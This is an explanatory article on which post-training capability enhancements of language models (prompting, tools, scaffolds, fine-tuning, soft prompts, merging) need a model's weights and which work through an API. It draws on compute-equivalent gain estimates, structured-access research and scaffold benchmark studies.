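# Which AI capability enhancements need a model's weights and which work through an API

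## What a language model exposes and what a capability enhancement is

A language model is a program that continues text. Its behaviour comes from its weights, a very large set of numbers that a developer adjusts to improve the program's predictions as it runs over a great deal of text. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model and change it. Some developers publish their weights, which makes the model open-weight. Others, including OpenAI and Anthropic, keep the weights of their strongest models private. Customers use those models through an API, an internet address where their software sends messages and receives text back.

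After its main training ends, a model can still do much better on a task with a different prompt, a web browser, ten attempts instead of one, or a little more training on the right examples. An API customer can rewrite a prompt as freely as the developer can, but cannot directly alter the model's layers. Which enhancements work through an API and which need the weights depends on what happens inside the model between the prompt and the reply.

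### One token through a model

A program called a tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary of tens or hundreds of thousands of entries. Each token becomes a list of numbers, and these lists pass through a stack of layers, often several dozen. Every layer multiplies them by its weights and mixes in information from earlier tokens. The intermediate numbers are called activations, and unlike the weights, they change from prompt to prompt.

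From the final activations the last layer computes one raw score, a logit, for every entry in the vocabulary. Take a toy model that knows only three tokens, "hot", "on" and "blue", and give it the prompt "The kettle is". Suppose the logits come out as 2, 1 and 0. A function called softmax turns them into probabilities by raising e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and dividing by the total:

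p(token) = exp(its logit) / sum of exp(logit) over the whole vocabulary

The three exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1.00, which add up to 11.11, so the probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Only the gaps between logits matter, so logits of 12, 11 and 10 would give the same probabilities.

The software then samples one token at random with those odds, so "hot" comes up two times in three. It adds the token to the text and runs the model again for the next one, so a reply of 500 tokens takes 500 rounds. Most providers let the user set a "temperature", a number that divides the logits before softmax. At a temperature of 0.5, the toy logits become 4, 2 and 0, and the probability of "hot" rises to 0.87.

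A chat endpoint, the kind of API address that returns only sampled text, gives the user the sampled token but none of the probabilities behind it. The user can estimate some of them by repeating the request. A thousand identical requests would return "on" about 240 times, which gives a fair estimate of its probability, but a token with a one-in-a-million chance would probably never appear.

### Why changing the weights takes a gradient

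Suppose the training text reads "The kettle is on" and the model gave "on" a probability of 0.24. Training measures the error as the negative logarithm of that probability, here 1.41. The gradient is a list of slopes, one for each number in the model, showing how steeply the error would rise or fall if that number increased slightly. The slope for each logit is its token's probability, with 1 subtracted if the token is the correct one. That gives 0.67 for "hot", −0.76 for "on" and 0.09 for "blue". Subtracting each slope from its logit would raise the probability of "on" from 0.24 to 0.55.

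The model computes its logits afresh for every prompt, so training has to change them by changing the weights. Backpropagation carries the slopes backwards through the layers, using the activations from the model's run on the prompt, to compute a slope for every weight. For a model with seven billion weights, nudging each one and rerunning the model would take seven billion runs per training step. Backpropagation finds all the slopes using about as much compute as a few runs. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model on scores for its own attempts, also uses backpropagation. *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go* (2026) describes reinforcement learning as a search through sampled attempts, followed by gradient updates that use the feedback to change the weights.

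The calculation needs all the weights and all the activations, so only whoever runs the model can do it. Several providers offer to do it for customers. The main way to avoid the calculation is merging, which uses simple arithmetic to combine the weights of models that other people have already trained.

### Capability enhancements and the compute-equivalent gain

A capability enhancement is a technique applied after a model's main training that improves its performance on some task. The standard treatment is *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, December 2023), which reviews these techniques under the name "post-training enhancements" and sorts them into five types.

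Tool use teaches a model to work with a calculator, a search engine or a browser. Prompting changes the input text, for instance by adding solved examples or asking for step-by-step working. Scaffolding is software around the model that feeds it context, runs its tool calls and controls what happens next. Solution selection generates many answers and picks one. Data generation produces more or better examples for fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a finished model.

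Ten more points on a mathematics test and ten more on a reading test are not the same achievement, so the authors needed a common unit. They chose training compute, the amount of calculation that goes into the main training run, because more of it reliably makes models better across the board. Their compute-equivalent gain takes four steps:

1. Measure the performance p of a model trained with compute C, without the enhancement.
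2. Measure the performance p* of the same model with the enhancement.
3. Estimate the compute C′ that a model would need to reach p* without the enhancement.
4. Divide C′ by C.

If a model with a calculator does as well as a model without one that was trained with five times the compute, the gain is 5.

The third step is the hard one, and Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own. They mostly looked in published papers for a small enhanced model that beat a larger plain one, which gives a lower bound on the gain. One paper fine-tuned GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, as a "verifier" that rates answers to school mathematics problems. A version with six to seven billion weights that submitted the best-rated of 100 answers beat the fine-tuned 175-billion-weight version, which had no verifier. All sizes of GPT-3 were trained on the same 300 billion tokens, so training the large one took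 about 26 times the compute, and the gain is at least that large.

Where no such pair existed, they interpolated. For example, another team had trained its verifier on human judgments of each reasoning step, which added about 8 percentage points. In the same paper, a model with roughly 200 times the compute scored 20 points higher. If scores grow with the logarithm of compute, 8 points correspond to about 8 times the compute (200 to the power 8/20).

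This is one example of each type, with their estimates:

| Type | Example | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as share of training compute | Cost per use, against the plain model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use | Toolformer, fine-tuned to call a calculator, search engine and other tools | over 20 on facts, arithmetic and dates; about 1 on translation | about 0.1% | 1× |
| Prompting | Chain of thought (step-by-step working) | over 9 on many benchmarks | none | 10× |
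| Scaffolding | LATS, an agent that searches over possible actions | over 10 on a coding benchmark | none | about 80× |
| Solution selection | Verifier rating 100 answers | over 26 on school mathematics | about 0.05% | 200× |
| Data generation | Orca, a small model trained on answers from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | about 10 on a range of benchmarks | about 2.5% | 1× |

Most of the enhancements in the study were worth more than a fivefold increase in training compute, and some more than a twentyfold increase, while fine-tuning typically cost under 1% of the original training run. Epoch AI, a research institute that took part in the study, summarized this as "5 to 20x more compute at less than 1% the cost" on its page *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, though the same page later gives 5 to 30 as the typical range.

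The 1% covers only the one-time compute. It excludes human labor and the extra compute needed to run the enhanced model, which is shown in the last column. The step-by-step verifier used about 0.001% of the training compute, but it also needed 800,000 human labels, which Davidson and colleagues estimate took thousands of hours.

### Where the measure breaks down

A large gain can mean that the enhancement is good, or that extra training compute does little for the task, so the plain model would need an enormous amount of it to catch up. Fine-tuning on cleaned scientific text, with a majority vote over many answers, had a gain of 1,200,000 on one mathematics benchmark and 6 on another. Davidson and colleagues called some of these figures implausible. They gave no figure for many scaffolds because the ratio has no meaning when the bare model cannot do the task at all, such as running a chemistry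 robot.

The choice of comparison models also affects the result. The estimate for chain of thought relied on PaLM, a Google model whose largest version was trained on too little text for its size. Better training would have made that version stronger and the gain smaller, and data from a later set of models did give much lower figures. The third step of the calculation assumes that scores rise smoothly with compute among the plain models, which may not be true. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) reports that models straight out of main training often score lower than ones built with less compute, whereas the best scores after post-training rise much more steadily.

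An enhancement may also help a large model more than a small one, as chain of thought usually does, and a single multiplier can't show this. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) therefore treats the gain as a function of the compute at which it is measured. The paper is about main training, and it compares the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the older LSTM. The Transformer's gain is 6.3 at one scale and 26 at thirty times that scale.

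The choice of benchmark also raises the reported gains, since researchers tend to publish the tests on which their method does well. InstructGPT, for example, is the OpenAI model that made training on human ratings standard. Its gain was over 3,900 when measured by how often human raters preferred its answers, which is what the training optimised, but it had no gain on many ordinary language benchmarks.

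### Later estimates

Nobody has redone the 2023 survey with controlled experiments. Lifland, Becker and Campos extended it most directly in *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements*. They added techniques, reduced gains that looked specific to one benchmark, and tried to estimate the combined gain from all the enhancements. To do this, they ranked the five types by gain, took the largest in full, raised the next to the power 0.6, the next to 0.36 and so on, and multiplied the results. They estimated a trend of about tenfold a year, with a range of 4 to 40 times depending on the discount, which they chose by judgment.

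That formula gives roughly 45,000 when applied to the running totals in their table. This is hard to believe, because they also think it practically impossible for any enhancement to bring GPT-2 up to GPT-4 at competitive programming, a gap they put at about 10,000 times the compute. They concluded that the measure "has serious flaws" and that forecasters would do better to follow raw performance.

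Reasoning models, which OpenAI introduced with o1 in 2024, came after the survey. Their developers train them with reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, from August 2025, fitted a curve of benchmark score against training compute for OpenAI's earlier models. From that curve, it estimated that GPT-4o would have needed about 9 times as much training compute to match o1 on a test of graduate-level science questions. Across benchmarks and model pairs, the estimates ran from 1 to 100 times, with 10 in the middle. The pairs are partly guesswork because the companies do not disclose which earlier model each reasoning model was built from. For Anthropic's Claude models, about half of the gain seemed to come from the training and half from letting the model write more before it answered.

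The idea that post-training takes very little compute has held up less well. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) trained small models with a fixed amount of compute, split in many different ways, and found that the best split gave reinforcement learning about 20% for a model of 50 million weights and 28% for one of 680 million. These models are tiny and the trend may not continue, but both shares are far above 1%. On the yearly rate of improvement, Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) lists only three estimates for post-training, including the 2023 survey, and judges that developers publish too little about their post-training compute for anyone to fit a trend.

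One experiment avoids most of these problems by not using the common unit. METR (2024), a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, ran successive versions of GPT-4 on 195 computer, research and reasoning tasks. The raw model, which had been through only its main training, solved about 5%. After OpenAI's own post-training, the figure was about 30%, an increase comparable to that from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4. METR then added better prompts, more tools and a reward model that chose among eight candidate actions at every step. This raised the figure to 38%, but the gain was not statistically significant. The first increase is probably somewhat inflated, since METR spent only a day or two getting the raw model to work as an agent.

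Davidson and colleagues sorted enhancements by technique, and their five types do not correspond to the level of access each enhancement needs. Toolformer learned to use tools through changes to the weights of an open model, while AutoGPT, a 2023 scaffold, gave GPT-4 internet access with prompts and ordinary software. Majority voting needs only the model's answers, but the 2021 verifier was a fine-tuned copy of the model itself. Orca required only text from GPT-4, but training it required the weights of the small model that learned from that text. RETRO, which the survey classes under tools, builds a retrieval mechanism into the network, and no chat endpoint allows that.

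METR could fine-tune only through OpenAI's service, which at the time accepted example answers and probably adjusted just a small part of the model. METR's 8 points are what an outside customer achieved that way in early 2024. METR thought that full access to the weights might have given substantially stronger results, but nobody outside OpenAI could measure the difference.

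## Levels of access, and how to tell which one a method needs

METR fine-tuned GPT-4 through OpenAI's service, which is an example of structured access. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) proposed this approach as an alternative to publishing a model. The developer keeps the weights on its own servers, and users interact with the model remotely.

### Why a developer would keep the weights

Shevlane's proposal combines two kinds of control. Use controls determine who may use a model and for what. Modification and reproduction controls stop users from altering the model or building their own version of it. A developer needs both because anyone who can retrain a model can remove its built-in restrictions.

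A file of weights is information that people can copy and inspect, but on the right computer it is also a tool. Shevlane argued that a developer who can only publish or withhold the information has no good middle option. Microsoft researchers looked for one with DialoGPT, a 2019 chatbot whose replies were often offensive, by publishing the model without the code that produces text. Users could get no replies from it unless they found replacement code online, which gave them the full chatbot. An API lets people use the tool without getting the file, and the developer can monitor their use, limit the number of requests and withdraw the service later.

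Shevlane also considered locking a copy that runs on the user's own machine. One method, MimosaNet, adds weights that leave the model's performance unchanged but make it collapse if anyone alters them. Another encrypts the weights so that the model works well only with a secret key. Shevlane thought protecting local copies would be difficult. An API could provide some of the benefits of open software, since the developer could offer fine-tuning as a service and vet each request. OpenAI was only planning to offer this for GPT-3 when Shevlane wrote the chapter. *Sharing Powerful AI Models*, Shevlane's shorter account of the same proposal, reports that customers were already fine-tuning GPT-3 this way.

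One objection is that this concentrates power in the developer. Shevlane replied that publishing weights gives each user freedom but no say in how others use the model, and that governments or independent bodies could take over decisions about access. Shevlane may be right about governance, but customers would still be limited to prompting and the methods someone else decides to offer.

### What researchers do with a model

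Shevlane left open how much of a model an API could expose. Bucknall and Trager (2023), in *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, approached the question by asking which kinds of access safety researchers use. Their taxonomy has four kinds of operation:

- Sampling means sending prompts and receiving text. It can include seeing the logits or choosing the sampling algorithm.
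- Fine-tuning can use examples, reinforcement learning or a custom loss function, the formula for the error that training reduces.
- Inspecting means looking at weights, activations or gradients.
- Modifying means changing weights or activations.

A fifth category, "meta", covers training data, technical details and related versions of the model.

Permission to inspect a model's internals is separate from permission to modify them. A researcher can set one component's output to zero and observe the effect without seeing the original values. A researcher can also train a probe, a small classifier that works on activations, without seeing the activations, if the provider's software feeds them to the probe.

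Bucknall and Trager reviewed 66 safety papers published between 2020 and April 2023. Of these, 32 studied models built by the researchers or their organisation, 22 used open models, 6 used an API, and 6 used a combination. None of the 19 papers on alignment (making models behave as their users want) relied on an API, compared with 5 of the 15 on evaluation. The sample probably overrepresents work on in-house models, because the search began with the publications of five AI organisations.

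They also interviewed 12 researchers. Seven, all academics, said access was a deciding factor in which projects they took on. Interviewees who test models were more content, because they could do much of their work by sampling. Seven of the 12 mentioned abilities that appear only in the largest models. One had wanted to study how models keep track of words that stand for other words, as x and y do in algebra. GPT-4 did this easily, but the open models whose internals the researcher could examine struggled.

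### Black, grey and white boxes

Auditors usually classify access as black-box, grey-box or white-box, terms that *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) borrowed from software testing. Black-box access lets an auditor send inputs and study the outputs, which *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes as typical of most outside evaluations. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as token probabilities or activations. White-box access is full access, including weights, gradients and fine-tuning.

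Casper and colleagues added a level just short of white-box access, called "de facto white-box" access. The auditor can run any calculation on the model, but the weights stay on the developer's servers. In their table of auditing techniques, this level allows gradient-based attacks, fine-tuning and the study of internal mechanisms. Of the techniques listed, only copying the weights requires full white-box access. A method can therefore use the weights without the user having them.

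Researchers draw the boundaries between levels differently. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, propose three levels for outside evaluators, meant to match the grades of "appropriate" access in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Each level combines access to the model with information about it. They count fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data as grey-box, and as white-box only if the evaluator also supplies the loss function. Casper and colleagues had counted all fine-tuning as white-box, although Casper is also an author of the 2026 paper.

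Other fields use the terms differently. In *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), grey-box access means having a deployed system's logs and prompts but not the model's weights. *Adapting in the Dark* (2026) counts a full list of output probabilities as black-box and the logits as grey-box. The two differ little, because the logarithm of each probability is its logit shifted by the same constant. The toy model's probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 have logarithms of about −0.4, −1.4 and −2.4, which are one apart, like the logits 2, 1 and 0.

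Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson (2024) argue in *Model Access should be a Key Concern in AI Governance* that a single scale from closed to open is also misleading because it suggests that each increase in access makes a model more useful by a steady amount and in every field. They urge evaluators to measure how different styles of access change the effectiveness of post-training enhancements.

### From audits to enhancement

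Some of this also applies to enhancement, including the distinction between using the weights and having them. The lists of operations apply too, because fine-tuning is the same calculation whether the aim is to uncover a hidden danger or to improve a model's legal drafting.

An auditor succeeds by finding one input that makes a model misbehave, but an enhancement has to help on most inputs, at a price someone will pay each time. A customer also needs to keep running a fine-tuned model, which an auditor can discard after the test. Charnock and colleagues discuss how long evaluators get with a model, which was under a week for two outside teams testing Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Such limits matter a great deal in an audit but very little to someone building a product.

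Auditors may also get things that customers do not. Charnock and colleagues' definition of black-box access includes raw reasoning traces (the working a model writes before its answer), versions of the model without safety training, and the option of switching off safety filters. A method described as needing "only black-box access" may therefore require more than an ordinary account provides.

### What a method reads and what it writes

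A more dependable test than labels such as "black-box" and "white-box" is to identify what each step of the algorithm must read from the model and write to it.

From shallow to deep, a method may read:

- sampled text
- the logprobs (logarithms of the probabilities) of a few likely tokens
- the probabilities of every token in the vocabulary
- activations
- gradients
- the weights themselves

It may write:

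- input text
- a logit bias, which is a number added to a chosen token's logit before sampling
- the lists of numbers that stand for the input tokens
- activations
- weights

Majority voting reads sampled answers and writes only prompts, so a chat endpoint is enough.

It helps to apply the test to each model separately. Building the 2021 verifier meant fine-tuning a model, which required reading gradients and writing weights. The model that produces the answers doesn't need that access, so a closed model could write the answers while a small open-weight one rates them. Building and using a method also need separate entries, because it may need deep access during a short training run and almost none afterwards.

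### What "requires the weights" can mean

When people say a method requires the weights, they may mean that it can't be computed without them. Merging is one example, because it combines the weights themselves.

They may instead mean that the method works worse without them. Casper and colleagues describe many black-box and grey-box attacks as "indirect or inefficient versions of white-box ones". Some of these attacks estimate a gradient by sending many queries and comparing the outputs, while anyone with the weights could compute it exactly. Similarly, the thousand identical requests to the toy model only estimate its probability of "on", which could be computed exactly from the weights. The weaker version may still be good enough, but only an experiment can show whether it is.

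The remaining possibility is that the provider does not permit it. The provider has the weights and could run nearly any calculation for a customer, so it chooses many of the limits on closed models based on what it wants to sell and what risks it will accept. Unlike a mathematical limit, such a limit can disappear quickly when the provider releases a new product, and return when its policy changes.

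### Text prompts and soft prompts

Prompt tuning shows why the distinctions matter, because two different things have similar names. A text prompt, or "hard" prompt, consists of ordinary tokens. Improving one by hand means reading the replies and writing new text, so it needs only a chat endpoint.

A model turns each input token into a list of numbers, its embedding, by looking it up in a fixed table. A soft prompt is a series of extra embeddings, placed in front of the embedded text, whose numbers no text can produce. Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021), in *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*, trained only these extra embeddings, backpropagating the error through all the model's layers while keeping its weights frozen. Each embedding in their largest model has 4,096 numbers, so a soft prompt of 100 embeddings has 409,600, compared with the model's 11 billion weights.

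On SuperGLUE, a set of eight language-understanding tasks, a soft prompt matched fine-tuning of all 11 billion weights. Lester and colleagues also reported that a much smaller model with a soft prompt beat GPT-3 with a text prompt, though GPT-3 was over 220 times larger. The two models come from different families, but when Lester and colleagues gave GPT-3's text prompts to their own models, the results fell far below GPT-3's at similar sizes, so the advantage does seem to come from the soft prompts. Li and Liang (2021) had earlier trained a similar prefix in *Prefix-Tuning*, but theirs feeds into every layer of the model, which requires write access to activations as well.

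Training a soft prompt this way requires reading gradients and writing embeddings, and a chat endpoint allows neither. *From Prompt Engineering to Programmatic Prompting* (2026) therefore classes prompt tuning as a form of model training, despite its name.

The gradients turn out to be replaceable. Sun, Shao and colleagues (2022), in *Black-Box Tuning for Language-Model-as-a-Service*, searched for a soft prompt by trial and error. Their prompt had 50 rows of 1,024 numbers, and 51,200 numbers are far too many to search blindly. So they searched over a list z of only 500 numbers, and a fixed random matrix A expanded it into a full prompt:

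p = Az + p₀

Here p₀ is a starting prompt. In each round the search draws 20 candidates for z, scores the resulting prompts by the model's error on the training examples, and shifts the next draw towards the better ones. A budget of 8,000 calls allows 400 rounds.

They tested this on RoBERTa, a 2019 model that fills in missing words, with 16 training examples per category and seven tasks. The average scores were:

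| Method | Average score | With a starting prompt trained on other data |
|---|---|---|
| Text prompt written by hand | 62.6 | – |
| Soft prompt, trained with gradients | 63.5 | 74.4 |
| Soft prompt, found by search | 73.0 | 83.9 |
| Fine-tuning of all weights | 78.9 | – |

Sun and colleagues suspect that gradient training fitted the tiny set of examples too closely. Their search beat full fine-tuning only with the head start, which applied to the three tasks that compare pairs of sentences. On a task with 14 categories, it stayed about 10 points behind. These results all come from one small model and may not hold for current ones.

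Despite its name, black-box tuning does not work through a chat endpoint, because the API has to accept embeddings. The method also needs logits to perform well. When Sun and colleagues scored candidates only by whether the answers were right, the search still ran but did significantly worse.

A method can need white-box access to find a prompt but not to use it. *Hard Prompts Made Easy* (2023) uses gradients to find a text prompt. It keeps a soft prompt, replaces each row with the nearest real token's embedding, computes the gradient there and uses it to update the soft prompt. Anyone can then type the resulting text into a chat window, even one for a different model, although it may not help there. Soft prompts do not transfer between models in this way because, as *RLPrompt* (2022) points out, different models do not share an embedding space.

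A customer can use a soft prompt on somebody else's servers only if the provider allows it. vLLM, a widely used program for serving models, accepts embeddings through its API if the operator turns on a setting, according to vLLM's *prompt embeds*. The caller then sends numbers instead of text, so NVIDIA's *Prompt Embeddings* lists access to the model's embedding layer, or a compatible one, as a prerequisite. IBM's *Prompt tuning* describes a service that also does the training. Customers supply pairs of inputs and desired outputs, and IBM's software computes the gradients and adjusts the prompt. The same page now marks the feature as deprecated and due for removal.

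### Minimum access for each family of methods

The table gives the least access that lets a user run each family of methods, including cases where a provider's service does the calculation.

| Family of methods | Must read | Must write | Minimum access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text prompts, tools and scaffolds | sampled text | input text | chat endpoint |
| Sampling many answers and choosing one | sampled text | input text | chat endpoint |
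| Distillation (training a student model on a teacher's outputs) | teacher's text, student's gradients | student's weights | chat endpoint for the teacher; fine-tuning service or own copy of the weights for the student |
| Methods based on logprobs or logit bias | logprobs of a few tokens | logit bias | grey-box |
| Decoding with the full next-token distribution | probability of every token | choice of next token | grey-box with all probabilities returned |
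| Soft prompts | gradients or logits | input embeddings | grey-box with embeddings accepted, or a tuning service |
| Supervised fine-tuning | gradients | weights | fine-tuning service |
| Reinforcement learning | sampled attempts, gradients | weights | reinforcement-learning service |
| Merging | weights of every model involved | weights | own copy of the weights |
| Editing activations | activations | activations | white-box |

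## Prompts, tools and agent software around a closed model

Prompts, tools and scaffolds act on a model only through the text of each request, so using them requires only a chat endpoint. Much of the evidence about them comes from open-weight models, which researchers can run thousands of times at low cost. The gains on closed models may be larger or smaller.

### Worked examples and retrieved documents

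A customer can put solved examples before the question in a prompt. *Meta-Harness* (Lee, Nair and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect on GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. The model had to predict criminal charges from case descriptions, diseases from symptoms, and the starting chemicals of a reaction from its product. Its average accuracy was 27.4% with no examples, 34.3% with eight, and 40.8% with all the available examples, which added about 12,000 tokens to each request. More than half of the gain from using all the examples came from the legal task, where accuracy rose from 7% to 29%. On nine other datasets, adding examples soon stopped helping, and using all of them instead of 32 lowered accuracy on seven.

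In retrieval, a search program looks through a collection of documents for the best matches to each question, and the scaffold pastes them into the prompt. Lee and colleagues tested this on 200 olympiad-level mathematics problems, searching a collection of more than 500,000 solved ones. Adding the five most similar solved problems raised the score of Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite by 8.5 points but lowered the scores of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini by 0.5 points and GPT-OSS-20B by 0.9. Examples chosen at random lowered GPT-OSS-20B's score by 5.8 points. A more careful selection procedure raised the scores of all five models in the test, by 4.7 points on average, so the choice of what to retrieve seems to matter more than retrieval as such.

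### Tool calls and the agent loop

A language model only produces text, so it cannot run a program or open a web page by itself. To give it a tool, the customer's software, or scaffold, adds the tool's name, purpose and inputs to the request. If the reply contains a call to that tool, the scaffold runs the tool and returns the result as text in the next request. METR's simplest scaffold for GPT-4 picked these calls out of ordinary text. Its next version used OpenAI's function-calling format, which separates them from the rest of the reply.

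Extra tools can make an agent perform worse. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) describes a case at the web-hosting company Vercel, where cutting an agent's tools from 15 to 2 raised its success rate from 80% to 100%. "Harness" is the more common word for a scaffold in recent papers.

An agent repeats the cycle of call and result until it finishes or runs out of budget. *Same Model, Different Harness* (Lewis, 2026) includes the log of one run on a bug in Django, a Python web framework. The bug comes from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bug reports that checks each fix by running tests. The table adds the steps that usually begin and end such a run.

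| Point in the run | What the scaffold does on the customer's computer | Contact with the model |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Puts together the instructions, tool descriptions and bug report | Writes input text |
| Every turn | Waits for the next proposed command | Reads sampled text |
| Turn 5 | Runs a command and saves the result, 683 lines long | Writes the result into the next request |
| Turn 32 | Detects a repeated tool call, seven turns after the first, with no change to the code in between | None |
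| Turn 33 | Adds a reminder to stop repeating and change approach | Writes input text |
| Turn 60 | Cuts the view of turn 5's result from 26,684 characters to 512 | Writes a shorter history |
| End | Runs the tests on the finished fix | None |

The scaffold can do all of this because a basic chat endpoint keeps no memory between requests. The scaffold resends the conversation on every turn and can edit it first.

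A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, its context window, so long prompts need editing. Lewis's scaffold starts trimming when the prompt reaches half the window. It keeps the four newest tool results whole and only the beginning and end of older ones. The length limit for an older result halves each time its age doubles. These fixed rules need no extra call to the model. Another method, compaction, replaces old parts of the conversation with a summary.

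Lewis tested the package of trimming, loop detection and some command safeguards with Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open-weight model from Alibaba. On 169 SWE-bench Verified tasks, with a context window of 20,480 tokens, the same scaffold solved 43 tasks without these features and 72 with them. On 316 tasks from the harder SWE-bench Pro, with a window of 49,152 tokens, the count rose from 31 to 72.

These gains are large, but the comparison scaffold stopped when its context window filled. With a window of 262,144 tokens, the two versions did about equally well on both benchmarks. Lewis also chose the trimming settings after earlier runs on the same families of benchmarks. The result matters mainly for jobs that outgrow the window.

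### Automatic prompt optimisation

People usually improve prompts by reading failures and rewriting the instructions. Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, automated this work. Their method needs a set of practice tasks, a way of scoring answers, and a second model (or the same one) to act as critic. It works as follows:

1. Start with a simple prompt and score it on every task in a validation set.
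2. Pick a prompt from the pool of candidates.
3. Run it on a small batch of other practice tasks, saving the model's working, its tool calls and any feedback, such as error messages from a compiler.
4. Show the critic the prompt, this record and the scores, and ask it to work out what went wrong and write a better prompt.
5. Run the new prompt on the same batch. If its average score is higher, add it to the pool and score it on the full validation set.
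6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 until the budget runs out, then keep the prompt with the best validation average.

Step 2 picks a prompt at random, with odds proportional to the number of validation tasks on which it does best. If prompt A does best on tasks 1 and 2, and prompt B only on task 3, GEPA picks A two times in three and B one time in three. Later rewrites can therefore still build on whatever makes B better at task 3. On four benchmarks with Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, this rule gave an average gain of 12.4 points, compared with 6.1 for always rewriting the prompt with the highest average.

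One of the test systems answers questions that require facts from two documents. It searches once, summarises what it found, and searches again. The starting prompt for the second search was "Given the fields question, summary_1, produce the fields query." GEPA's final version was many paragraphs long and instructed the model to search for whatever the first document had left out, not to rephrase the question. For example, if the first document gave the population of a parish and the question was about the region, the next query should name the region.

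On GPT-4.1 mini, a closed OpenAI model, the prompt optimiser GEPA raised the average score over six benchmarks from 53.0 to 65.2. The largest gain was on the two-document questions, from 38 to 69. Runs with Qwen3-8B took between about 1,800 and 7,100 attempts per benchmark, mostly to score candidate prompts on the validation set. A customer pays for these attempts only once, and GEPA's prompts are up to nine times shorter than those of an earlier optimiser that includes worked examples.

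The same approach can rewrite the whole scaffold. In Lee and colleagues' system, a coding agent reads the code, scores and full logs of every earlier scaffold, then writes new ones. A typical run tests about 60 scaffolds in a few hours. On the three classification tasks, the system reached 48.6%, compared with 40.8% for putting every example in the prompt, and used slightly fewer tokens. When the agent saw only code and scores, its median scaffold got 34.6% on the practice tasks, compared with 50.0% when it also saw the logs.

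Optimisers of this kind can fit their practice tasks too closely. Lee and colleagues used the same tasks to search for scaffolds and to measure them on TerminalBench-2, a set of 89 difficult command-line tasks, though they checked the scaffolds for leaked answers. *SoL-Pi* (2026) cites a study by Wang and colleagues that found only limited gains from such methods on tasks kept out of the search.

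### Experiments that change only the scaffold

METR's 2024 study of GPT-4, which found an 8-point gain, was an early attempt to measure the effect of scaffolding with the model fixed. METR also ran two popular open-source agents, AutoGPT and one built with the LangChain toolkit, and both did noticeably worse than METR's simplest scaffold on the same model.

Recent comparisons of coding scaffolds mostly find small differences in success and large ones in token use. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) tested three open-weight models in three scaffolds on 642 tasks. Differences between tasks explained 32% of the variation in success, the choice of model 2.7%, and the scaffold 0.3%. One of the models, Kimi K3, used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in one scaffold and 2.6 million in another.

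Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, ran two models in three scaffolds on 50 command-line tasks. For a given model, success rates differed by at most 8 percentage points between scaffolds, and with so few tasks, most of these differences could be due to chance. With Qwen 3.6 Plus, Goose used about 28,000 tokens per solved task and OpenCode about 1.15 million. Some of that gap may come from how the two count tokens, since Goose reports only a total. On failed tasks, Goose tended to stop when stuck, OpenHands more often submitted a wrong solution, and OpenCode more often ran out of time.

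A more elaborate scaffold can perform worse than a simple one. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) tested four models on 58 chains of linked coding requests, running each model in mini-swe-agent, a deliberately minimal scaffold, and in three alternatives. No alternative raised any model's success rate, and in five of the twelve comparisons the alternative was clearly worse.

Other comparisons show far larger gaps. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* cites the HAL agent leaderboard, where Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% in the coding scaffold SWE-agent and 34% in a general-purpose one. GPT-5 scored 46% and 12% in the same two scaffolds. On the TerminalBench-2 leaderboard, Claude Opus 4.6 ranged from 58.0% in Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding agent, to 81.8% in ForgeCode. However, Lee and colleagues could not reproduce the top score from ForgeCode's public code,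 and teams tune their scaffolds to TerminalBench-2.

The size of the gap probably depends on the scaffolds being compared. In the studies with small gaps, all the scaffolds were competent coding tools, and a capable model could work in any of them. Large gaps appear when one scaffold lacks something the task needs, or when a team has spent months fitting one to the test.

Changes to the agent software nearly tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games with no stated rules. The score compares the number of moves with a human player's. In July 2026, the model scored 13.3% on the public games with the benchmark's official scaffold. In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), Ilan Bigio and Ted Sanders traced much of the low score to that scaffold. The scaffold discarded the model's private reasoning after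 every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. It also deleted the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. Keeping the reasoning and replacing deletion with compaction raised the score to 38.3% and cut output tokens to about a sixth.

According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that its official scores leave out provider-specific settings to keep comparisons between companies fair. It has since begun to publish scores both with and without those settings. Its September 2026 report, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, compares a standard scaffold, where the model can carry forward only the notes it chooses to write, with a "provider adapter", which keeps the hidden reasoning and uses compaction. Across all levels of reasoning effort, the model scored between 17.5% and 62.7% in the standard scaffold and between 96.7% and 99.9% with the adapter.

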